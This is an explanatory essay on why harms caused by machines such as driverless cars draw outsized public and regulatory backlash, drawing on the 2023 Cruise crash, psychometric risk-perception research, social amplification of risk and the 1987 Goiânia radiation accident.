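# Why machine-caused harms provoke outsized backlash and what this means for AI oversight

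## What counts as an outsized reaction to a harm

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and that the taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The public and regulatory response centred on the taxi, and within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

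Many psychologists and engineers think that people react more strongly to a harm from a machine than to the same harm from a person, and that this backlash (anger, loss of trust, and demands for punishment or restriction) can hold back a useful technology. Some experiments find the reverse. Part of the confusion arises because people who call a reaction "outsized" seldom say what they are comparing it with. They can mean that it is large for the amount of harm, larger than the reaction a person would face for causing the same harm, or larger than the event warrants as a warning of future harms. A reaction can be outsized in one of these senses but not another, so each sense needs its own evidence.

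### Reaction per unit of harm

The simplest measure is the ratio of reaction to damage. A researcher divides the number of news stories, hearings, fines or suspended permits by the number of deaths and injuries, then compares the result for machines with the result for another hazard. The evidence comes from media databases, enforcement records and casualty statistics.

By this measure the response to Cruise was very large. One person suffered serious injuries but survived, and a hit-and-run with that outcome does not ordinarily lead to a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. Automated vehicles drew renewed criticism in the city, as CBS News noted in *Hit-and-run driver strikes pedestrian, who is then run over by robotaxi*. By January 2024 the chief executive had resigned, and the US Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California agencies had all opened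 investigations, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

The ratio's weakness is that it assumes a reaction should grow in proportion to the casualty count, which risk analysts have long disputed. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, examined proposals to model the social cost of an accident that kills N people as a function of N<sup>α</sup>. If α equals 1, one accident with 100 deaths has the same social cost as 100 accidents with one death each. If α equals 1.5, the single large accident counts for 1,000 units, while the 100 smaller ones still count for 100 in total. A common view put α above 1. Slovic and colleagues concluded that no function of N alone was adequate, in part because accidents are signals of future trouble, so one that does little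 direct harm may have immense consequences. If they are right, a high ratio of reaction to harm is a reason to look further but does not by itself show that the reaction is mistaken.

### Reaction compared with the same harm from a person

A reaction to a machine-caused harm is outsized, as the term is used here, if people judge the machine more harshly than they would judge a human for the same act with the same result. A difference in either direction is called a blame asymmetry. To find one, a researcher has to hold the act and the result constant and change only who or what did it. Two real crashes almost never differ only in whether a human or a machine was driving.

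We can't tell from the Cruise crash whether San Franciscans would have been gentler with a person who had dragged the pedestrian, even though a human driver and a driverless car hit her seconds apart. Cruise itself emphasized the comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that an outside review found the company fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. But the human driver hit the pedestrian without braking first and then left, while the Cruise car braked, though late, and then drove on with her underneath it. Officials also knew who Cruise was and had issued it permits, whereas the suspension order from the state's motor vehicle department, California DMV (2023), referred to the other party only as "an unknown third-party vehicle". And part of the official action concerned what Cruise had failed to tell regulators afterwards.

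Experiments can better isolate the effect of a machine causing the harm, because participants read the same short story with the driver randomly described as a person or a machine. But the results depend on the story. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two contrasting findings from earlier work. One group of researchers found less blame for the automated member of a human-machine driving team when both had erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested.

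Whether a reaction is outsized also depends on which human driver the machine is compared with. As Koopman points out, the technical report that Cruise commissioned acknowledged that an alert and attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car did badly compared with that driver, but the answer is less obvious if it is compared with the human driver who was actually there and drove off. Most people do not have the average driver in mind either. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a majority of respondents in an earlier survey rated their own driving as above average, so the claim that a car is "safer than the average human driver" does not impress them. The same paper reports that researchers overwhelmingly ask how risky people find automated vehicles and seldom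 ask how risky they find the human drivers around them. Surveys that cover only automated vehicles can show that people fear them, but not that people fear them more than they fear human drivers.

### Reaction compared with what the event reveals

Besides the damage it does, an accident has a signal value, which is how much it seems to reveal about the chance of further and worse incidents. By this measure, a reaction is outsized when it goes beyond what the new information supports. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) uses a similar standard. It argues that fear leads people to neglect how probable a bad outcome is, and that indignation adds to the overreaction when somebody else has imposed the risk.

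The evidence in this case comes from engineering and statistics: what failed, how many other machines share the fault, how far they drive, and how often the fault will cause harm. Some of these figures exist for the Cruise crash. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) stated that all 950 units of its driverless system had the same faulty collision software, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is one such collision every one to ten years for a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year, and 10 to 100 a year for a fleet that drives a billion. The estimate is the company's own, made under pressure in a few weeks, and its range spans a factor of ten. Still, it shows why one injury could reasonably concern people who had never been near the crash, since the whole fleet shared the fault, whereas a human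 driver who panics does not pass that flaw on to other drivers.

The motor vehicle department reasoned this way. In its order, it concluded from one crash that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. It then extended the worry to cars that Cruise was running under a different permit than the car in the crash.

Shared software can also justify a milder response, because one repair can reach every copy. Cruise wrote that with its update the car would have stayed where it was on October 2. A suspension that made sense before such a repair may be excessive afterward, if the repair fixes everything the crash revealed. Koopman thinks the crash revealed much more than the recall addressed. In his reconstruction, the car kept accelerating while a pedestrian was crossing its lane, lost track of her after the other vehicle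 hit her, and could have avoided touching her if it had braked as soon as she entered its path. If he is right, the crash was a stronger signal than the company's figure implies, and a harsher response was easier to justify.

The response to Cruise was outsized for the injury it followed. The case doesn't show whether a person would have faced a milder response. Whether the response was also out of proportion to the future risk the incident revealed depends on a technical dispute about what had gone wrong.

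### The responses that studies measure

"Reaction" is also too broad a word. Studies of machine-caused harm measure at least six different things.

| Response | What it is | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | A judgment that a party is at fault for the harm | Ratings, or percentages of fault divided among the parties |
| Moral outrage | Anger at a wrong, often with a wish to punish | Ratings of anger and of deserved punishment |
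| Trust | Readiness to make oneself vulnerable to a system or its operator | Survey questions, or choices to rely on the system or override it |
| Acceptance of risk | The level of risk that people say, or show by their behaviour, that they tolerate | Questions about how safe a machine must be, or records of use |
| Legal liability | A duty to pay or to answer in court | Verdicts, settlements and mock-jury decisions |
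| Demand for regulation | Support for bans, permits, testing or other limits | Polls, votes and official action |

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as interchangeable, though they are different constructs. "Acceptance" is especially ambiguous. Biały and colleagues use it to mean willingness to use AI, which is different from how much risk a person will tolerate from other people's machines. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and about 12% on survey experiments, so most of this literature records people's answers to questions, and far less of it records what they do after a harm.

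The responses can conflict, even within one person. People say that an automated vehicle should save the greater number of lives, but they want to buy one that protects its passengers. A company that follows their moral judgment may lose them as customers.

Blaming a machine does not necessarily make the company that deployed it liable. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants stories about harms from generative AI and asked them to divide the fault as a juror would. About 36% of participants assigned some of it to the AI system itself. The experimenters then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on the method of calculation, participants moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim rather than to the company. Contributory negligence bars a victim with any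 fault from compensation, so under that doctrine harsh blame for a machine could leave the injured person with nothing. A study that measured only blame would record a severe reaction even if the company paid nothing.

### Supervised and driverless cars

In automated driving, who is to blame depends on whether a person was supposed to be watching. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must respond when the system asks. Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis, need no human help within limits such as a mapped part of a city, and Level 5 vehicles have no such limits.

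A Level 4 car may still carry a safety driver, as test cars often do. "Driverless" means that no person on board supervises the software. The Cruise car was driverless in this sense, and no remote operator was watching it continuously. When the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it did not suspend the company's permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

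Evidence from supervised cars does not easily apply to driverless ones, because the public can blame the human driver of a supervised car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of how drivers experience partial automation, cites earlier findings that outside observers might wrongly blame such drivers for accidents. Its own exploratory results tentatively suggest that drivers feel less responsible when they intervene only slightly. If so, drivers and the public may hold quite different views of who was responsible for a crash.

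### The regulators

Three agencies appear repeatedly in the record of American incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level and can investigate, demand reports and seek civil penalties. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report specified crashes of vehicles with Level 2 assistance or with full automated driving systems, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise sets out. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy automated vehicles on the state's roads, and can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes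 that the two state agencies have overlapping jurisdiction. San Francisco had earlier asked the CPUC to insist on safety requirements before letting the fleets expand.

Suspending a person's driving licence takes one driver off the road. A driverless-car company's permit covers its whole fleet, so the only equivalent step takes every car off the road. Some of what looks like special severity towards machines may come from this difference in what a permit covers, regardless of how officials or the public feel.

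### The 2017 prediction

Before driverless taxis were a business, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) predicted "outsized reactions in the face of inevitable accidents" in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*. Their main example was the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. Every major news organisation covered it, which was true of none of the other 40,200 traffic deaths in the United States that year. They expected an even larger reaction the first time an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian or a child.

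Shariff and colleagues attributed the reaction partly to sensational coverage, which makes people judge a risk to be higher by bringing examples easily to mind and stirring strong feeling. Another cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. In particular, people lose faith faster in an algorithm that errs than in a person who makes a comparable mistake. Shariff and colleagues warned that consumers could stay away, politicians could impose "suffocating restrictions", and courts and juries could make liability too expensive to bear. They advised companies to prepare the public for accidents and not to promise infallibility, and suggested that politicians, if they had to act, could offer "fear placebos", visible and cheap gestures that calm people without holding back the technology.

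The article was a commentary and reported no new experiment. It also mixed the three comparisons. The Autopilot example concerns reaction per unit of harm, algorithm aversion concerns the difference between machines and people, and the advice to inform the public about "actual risk levels" concerns future risk. The example is also limited because Autopilot is a supervised system and because this was its first known death, which would have drawn reporters through novelty alone. The placebos are good advice only if the fear exceeds the danger, and in 2017 no company had driven enough miles without a driver to show whether it did.

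But the prediction was specific enough to test, and cars are a convenient way to test it. Machines and people do the same job on the same streets, the injuries are physical and countable, and an experimenter can replace a human driver with an automated one by changing a few words of a story. Car studies are prominent despite their small number. Only 10 of the 251 studies in the review by Biały and colleagues dealt with automated vehicles, compared with 29 on security and 26 on healthcare, although a search built around the term "AI" may have missed much transport research.

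Ratings of many hazards can show which qualities go with fear, and surveys can show what people say they will tolerate. Experiments can test whether people judge a harm differently when a machine causes it instead of a person. Studies of judges and jurors can show how such judgments lead to legal liability. The record of real incidents can show what the public and officials did, but not what they would have done if a person had been driving.

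## Risk perception research: why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls

Cars kill far more people every year than nuclear power does, but nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to explain such gaps, at first by studying what people do and later by asking them what they think. Many psychological explanations of backlash against machines draw on this work, although it was originally developed for older hazards such as reactors and pesticides.

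### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr reasoned that a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error, so the risks it has long lived with show what it will tolerate. He estimated each activity's risk from accident statistics, in deaths per hour of exposure, and its benefit in dollars per person per year. He then drew one curve for activities people choose, such as skiing, and another for those they can hardly avoid, such as using electric power.

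Two of his findings became famous. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. The exponent for voluntary activities was 1.8. The involuntary curve had rested on only four points, one of which (natural hazards) had no estimated benefit, and without that point the exponent was about 6. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. The new curves also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depended on the level of benefit, and no single figure such as 1,000 could describe it. Some of the inputs were also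 uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen used another plausible method and got about $100. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept.

In a 1970 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Starr said he had stressed the "approximate and exploratory nature of the analysis". Otway and Cohen complained that other writers often cited his results without the qualifications. Starr counted motor vehicles among the involuntary activities, so in his scheme a car does not change category when software takes over the driving. The factor of 1,000 therefore can't be applied to driverless cars on the grounds that people choose to drive but do not choose to share the road with a robot.

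### Asking people directly

Accident records can't show how large people thought a risk was when they accepted it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked people directly, in a study called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Researchers now call this approach the psychometric paradigm. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013, and kept the procedure almost unchanged:

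1. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, among them handguns, nuclear power, motor vehicles, vaccinations and food colouring.
2. Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Other participants did the same for benefits to society.
3. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. If it was not, they wrote how many times safer the item would have to be. If it could acceptably be riskier, they wrote by how much.
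4. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, how new and how controllable its risk was.
5. The researchers averaged the ratings over all participants and calculated how closely each pair of qualities went together across the 30 items.

Many of the qualities overlapped. In the 2013 ratings, hazards that the people exposed to them did not understand well tended to be hazards that science did not understand well either (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). Hazards that people dreaded tended to be ones they thought fatal (0.75). Factor analysis uses these overlaps to replace many scales with a few underlying dimensions. If z<sub>ij</sub> is the standardized average rating of hazard j on quality i, a model with two dimensions is

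z<sub>ij</sub> ≈ a<sub>i1</sub>F<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>F<sub>2j</sub>

Here F<sub>1j</sub> and F<sub>2j</sub> are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions. The loadings a<sub>i1</sub> and a<sub>i2</sub> measure how strongly the quality correlates with each dimension, on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of the variation that a dimension accounts for is the sum of its nine squared loadings divided by nine. In 2013 this was 4.23/9, or 47%, for one dimension and 3.31/9, or 37%, for the other.

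The 47% dimension is unknown risk. The qualities that load most heavily on it are being unknown to the people exposed (0.98), new (0.88), unknown to science (0.85) and delayed in effect (0.83). The other dimension is dread risk, which combines gut-level dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88), potential to kill many people at once (0.85), fatal consequences (0.67) and involuntary exposure (0.65).

In 1978, control and voluntariness belonged with unknown risk, and the second dimension consisted mainly of how fatal the consequences were. The usual description of dread risk as uncontrollable and involuntary comes from later studies with more hazards and more scales. Slovic summarized these studies in *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987).

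Slovic reported that dread was the better of the two predictors. The more dread a hazard carried, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, whereas a group of experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. Yet lay people gave low figures when Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked them how many deaths nuclear power caused in an average year. They thought a disastrous year could bring vastly more.

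### Driving, nuclear power and driverless cars compared

The table gives the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected for motor vehicles and nuclear power. Their participants did not rate driverless cars, so the last column contains only inferences from how a driverless car differs from an ordinary one.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Motor vehicles (measured) | Nuclear power (measured) | Driverless car compared with motor vehicles (inferred) |
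|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 3.04 | 5.08 | Similar for passengers, perhaps higher for pedestrians |
| Immediate to delayed | 2.23 | 4.39 | Similar |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.14 | 3.59 | Higher |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.15 | 2.47 | Higher |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.41 | 2.19 | Lower |
| New to old | 5.70 | 3.73 | Lower |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 4.10 | 5.97 | Similar for one crash, higher if people imagine a fault across a fleet |
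| Calm to dread | 2.56 | 5.28 | Uncertain |
| Not fatal to fatal | 4.68 | 5.71 | Similar |

Driving rates low on unknown risk and near the middle on dread. Nuclear power ranks first of the 30 items on dread but ranked only 10th on unknown risk in 2013, after standing out on both in 1978. A driverless car would probably rate higher on unknown risk than an ordinary car, because it is newer and its passengers understand it less. It would probably also rate somewhat higher on dread, because passengers can't steer or brake.

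Lack of control does not always come with dread, so it is hard to guess how much more people will dread a hazard they cannot control. Participants thought people had less control over the risks of railways (3.52) than over those of motor vehicles, and that railway accidents were more likely to kill many at once (5.08). Yet they dreaded railways (2.47) no more than motor vehicles. A dreaded hazard also does not always seem likely to kill. Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread dimension, but its score for the risk of dying was 34, against 50 for motor vehicles and 64 for nuclear power.

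Fox-Glassman and Weber also estimated how the two dimensions combine:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × (unknown risk) + 4.36 × (dread risk)

Surprisingly, the minus sign means that people gave higher risk scores to hazards they thought were better known. If a driverless car is one unit higher than an ordinary car on both dimensions, the formula puts its perceived risk only 0.12 lower. That figure is not reliable for a new technology, because participants thought that science understood nearly all of the 30 items well, and because newness raised perceived risk when Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine qualities separately. But the result does show that "people fear the unknown" oversimplifies the evidence.

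### Signal value and the affect heuristic

Slovic's 1987 article also argued that the signal value of a single accident tends to be greatest when the hazard ranks high on both dread and unknown risk. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families, because it happens in a familiar system that people think they understand. Slovic's main contrasting example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but was very costly for the industry.

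If this is right, the first serious injuries from driverless cars should attract more attention than the same injuries from human drivers, and the gap should narrow as the cars become familiar, provided nothing worse happens. People could react this way without any special hostility to machines, because they learn almost nothing new about human drivers from a crash that one of them causes.

Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for judging a risk by how good or bad one feels about its source. People who like a technology tend to think its risks are low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. In reality, risk and benefit often rise together, since a society has little reason to keep a dangerous technology that is useless. But people who find a technology useful usually also think it safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value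 Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across fields such as gene technology and nuclear energy.

The best evidence that feeling produces this pattern comes from experiments by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues in 2000. When they told people only about a technology's benefits, many changed their judgment of its risks too. The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit also became stronger when people had to answer quickly. A crash might have the reverse effect, lowering people's opinion of the benefits of driverless cars even though it gives them no information about those benefits.

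Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically no correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 items. This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because the heuristic is about how one person's judgments of risk and benefit are related, and no participant rated both.

### Measurements of AI and automated vehicles

Researchers have adapted the psychometric approach to AI, mostly in a shortened form. *Perception Gaps* compares the views of the public with those of academic AI experts, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines what the public expects of AI, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares views in Germany and China. All three focus on overall risk, benefit and value. These ratings show whether people think AI is worth its risks, but not whether it frightens them the way nuclear power does.

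*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) is the closest large study on cars, based on a survey of 2,000 people in July 2019. People's acceptance of autonomous cars was related to how risky they thought AI-based robot technology was, how much they knew about it, and its "image", meaning the good or bad feelings it called up. The result for image fits the affect heuristic, although a survey taken at one moment can't establish that the feelings came first. Very few people had ridden in a car with nobody at the wheel when the survey was taken.

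Lack of control is the quality of dread risk that most clearly separates a driverless car from an ordinary one, and experiments have tested a similar quality, autonomy, in AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading that the AI was autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening, more so than reading that it was sentient. But it did not change participants' policy preferences, even though feeling threatened and wanting regulation are both common parts of backlash.

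AI is also hard to place on the unknown dimension, because people know some of its failures well and others hardly at all. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios of chatbot failures. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that began earlier, such as a developer's improper collection of data. A single rating of how "known" AI's risks are would hide this difference. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. That agrees with the minus sign in the 2013 formula and gives companies little reason to expect that explaining a system will calm people.

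Opinions about AI can also change quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans answer questions before and after reading about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. A group of 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially in a single session. The researchers did not follow up with participants afterwards, so the shift may have been brief.

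None of these four experiments and surveys used the dread and unknown scales, so the driverless car's place in the table is still an inference, even though driverless cars are now on public roads.

### How well the theory holds up

The broad pattern has changed little. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that participants in 2013 ranked the 30 items by risk much as the League members had in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation in the nine qualities and together explained about 60% of the differences in perceived risk.

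The link between perceived risk and the demand for more safety did not last. In 1978 people wanted the largest risk reductions for the items they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, but participants on average found the present risk from handguns about acceptable. The group that scored the risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, although they thought nuclear power was riskier. These multiples are erratic (the same group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer) and come from only 33 people, so they don't show that the public wants larger safety improvements for cars than for reactors. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people will demand restrictions on whatever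 they rate as very risky.

The two dimensions also fit a much larger set of hazards less neatly. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, on the same nine qualities. One dimension closely resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Unknown risk did not reappear as a separate dimension. Newness and lack of knowledge were tied to the dread-like dimension at least as closely as to the second one, which explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. The nine qualities together still predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, so the standard scales miss some of what predicts perceived risk.

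The dimensions also depend on what researchers ask. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* used 11 other questions about 54 consumer products and found the dimensions of benefits, dread and individual responsibility. It placed control with blame under individual responsibility, not with dread. This grouping may be more useful for driverless cars, because a passenger who has no control is also hard to blame.

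The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that psychometric studies make the theory look far more powerful than it is, because they usually average ratings across participants before looking for patterns. When he analysed individual people's ratings, the standard qualities explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

Averaging risk ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variation that dread explains. In a made-up example, differences in dread between hazards contribute a variance of 1 to people's ratings, and everything peculiar to the individual rater contributes a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in single ratings. If a researcher averages the ratings of 75 people whose peculiarities are independent of one another, dread still contributes 1, but the rest shrinks to 4/75, or about 0.05. Dread then explains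 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the variation in the averaged ratings, even though the individual ratings are the same.

Defenders of the paradigm reply that its purpose is to explain why nuclear power seems riskier than driving, not why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does. Averages are the right data for comparing hazards, but relying on them limits how well the theory can explain backlash. A few very angry people can drive a public campaign while the average rating hardly moves. Participants in 2013 agreed only moderately about which items were riskiest, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). *Mapping acceptance* proposes a survey method that measures both the average view of a technology and how individuals differ.

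These ratings do not directly predict how people will react to a particular accident. Participants rate "motor vehicles" or "nuclear power" as a whole, so every driverless car has the same position on the two dimensions. The ratings leave out details that can change how angry people become, such as a sympathetic victim, a video of the crash or a company that withholds part of the story from regulators.

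News of recent deaths may also change the ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their survey in August 2013, weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. Since 1978, the ratings for private aviation and handguns had moved further towards the "kills many at once" end of the scale than those for any other item. The researchers suspected that the recent news was partly responsible, but could not test this because they had no ratings from earlier that summer.

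## Social amplification: how one incident becomes a public crisis

People rate hazards in a survey alone and from memory, but they learn about an actual accident from reporters, officials, companies, campaigners and friends, who pass on some details and leave out others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to describe how this process can turn an event that experts consider minor into one with large social and economic consequences. Slovic was a co-author, and the framework combines his work on risk perception with ideas from sociology, anthropology and media research.

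### How the framework works

"Amplification" comes from communications theory. A transmitter that relays a message strengthens some of the signals it receives, weakens or drops others, adds some of its own and sends the result onward. Kasperson and colleagues applied this idea to news of a hazard, roughly in the following order:

1. An event occurs, such as an accident, a chemical leak or the discovery of a defect.
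2. Signals about it go out. They include facts, conclusions that someone has drawn from the facts, judgments about whether the situation is acceptable, and symbols such as a mushroom cloud.
3. "Amplification stations" filter the signals and pass them on. Among the stations are scientists, safety agencies, news organisations, activist groups, and circles of friends and colleagues.
4. People interpret what reaches them, using mental shortcuts, their values and the opinions of their social groups. They judge the event's signal value, and may begin to shun a place or product linked to it.
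5. Their behaviour has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, higher insurance costs, protests, new rules and distrust of other technologies.

People then react to the secondary effects, which can cause more effects further from the original incident. In the 1980s, for example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever had made it, fell by more than 25%. These reactions can even increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

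Kasperson and colleagues thought that the effect of information about a hazard depends on its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. A large number of stories can raise concern even if they are balanced, because they keep the hazard in people's minds and because reassurance seldom removes fear once people have been alarmed. Disputes among experts suggest that nobody understands the danger. Their example of drama is a report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. All of these were hypotheses, and they called their framework "fledgling".

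### Attenuation

The same process can shrink the response to a hazard, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the highly carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. They thought people need some attenuation to cope with the many everyday risks they face, but that it can lead them to neglect serious ones. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, adds car accidents to the list. It also describes a study of the American opioid crisis, in which a muted public response before 2011 allowed the problem to grow into a national emergency.

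Several features of road deaths make attenuation likely. Roughly 40,000 people die on United States roads each year, about 110 a day, but the deaths are scattered across the country and each has little signal value. Most adults also have long personal experience of cars, and Kasperson and colleagues give driving as their example of experience that reassures people.

The wording of crash reports may contribute. University researchers examined media reports on 200 crashes that killed or seriously injured cyclists or pedestrians. In 80% of the crashes, the main actor in the report was a vehicle rather than a person, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *how crashes are reported influences attitudes* (2019). Tara Goddard, an urban planning researcher who worked on the study, said that phrases such as "hit by a car" put distance between the driver and the crash.

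News coverage of other hazards is not proportional to deaths either. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media.

Attenuation, in which the public pays too little attention to a risk, complicates the claim that people overreact to machines. If ordinary road deaths get too little attention, a death caused by a driverless car will provoke a stronger reaction than one caused by a human driver, even when the reaction to the driverless car is about right. The size of the gap doesn't show which reaction is mistaken.

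### The Goiânia accident

A radiation accident in Brazil is one of the clearest examples of the whole sequence. On September 13, 1987, two scrap collectors in Goiânia, a city of about a million people, removed part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. The part contained caesium-137, a radioactive material that glowed blue in the dark. Over the following days, people shared fragments with friends and relatives, and some rubbed the powder on their skin.

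The direct harm was serious but limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the accident, *Radiation sources*, reports four deaths among 20 people who needed hospital treatment. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. The agency's full report, *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), adds that 28 people suffered radiation burns.

The news broke at the end of September, after a doctor had recognized the symptoms and a physicist had measured the radiation. *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988), an anthropologist's account based on two visits and many interviews, describes the result as a virtual panic. Several groups amplified the alarm, and press coverage was sensational. A Brazilian Green politician brought in a German physicist, and newspapers printed the physicist's radiation readings, which Petterson considered grossly exaggerated.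 States that competed with Goiás, the state around the city, played up the accident to drive down the price of its products.

Residents of Goiânia saw the news as a threat to themselves and queued to be scanned with a Geiger counter, although the government tried to discourage them. About 5,000 of the first 60,000 people scanned had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated. Residents also faced stigma when they travelled. Hotels in other cities turned them away, pilots refused to fly with them on board, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained official certificates that they were not contaminated.

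Petterson recorded these economic effects:

| What changed | By how much |
|---|---|
| Wholesale value of the state's farm produce | Fell 50% within two weeks of the announcement |
| Prices of clothing, textiles and other goods made in and around the city | Fell about 40% |
| Taxed sales in October and November | Fell 30% on average, a loss of perhaps $20 million |
| Hotel occupancy in Caldas Novas, a nearby hot-spring resort | Fell about 35% |
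| Hotel rooms in Goiânia, normally almost full at that season | About 40% empty for six weeks |
| Conventions due to take place in the city | At least four cancelled |

The state's main crops grew outside the city, and nobody showed that they or the manufactured goods were contaminated. The IAEA found that fruit needed countermeasures only within 50 metres of the main contaminated sites.

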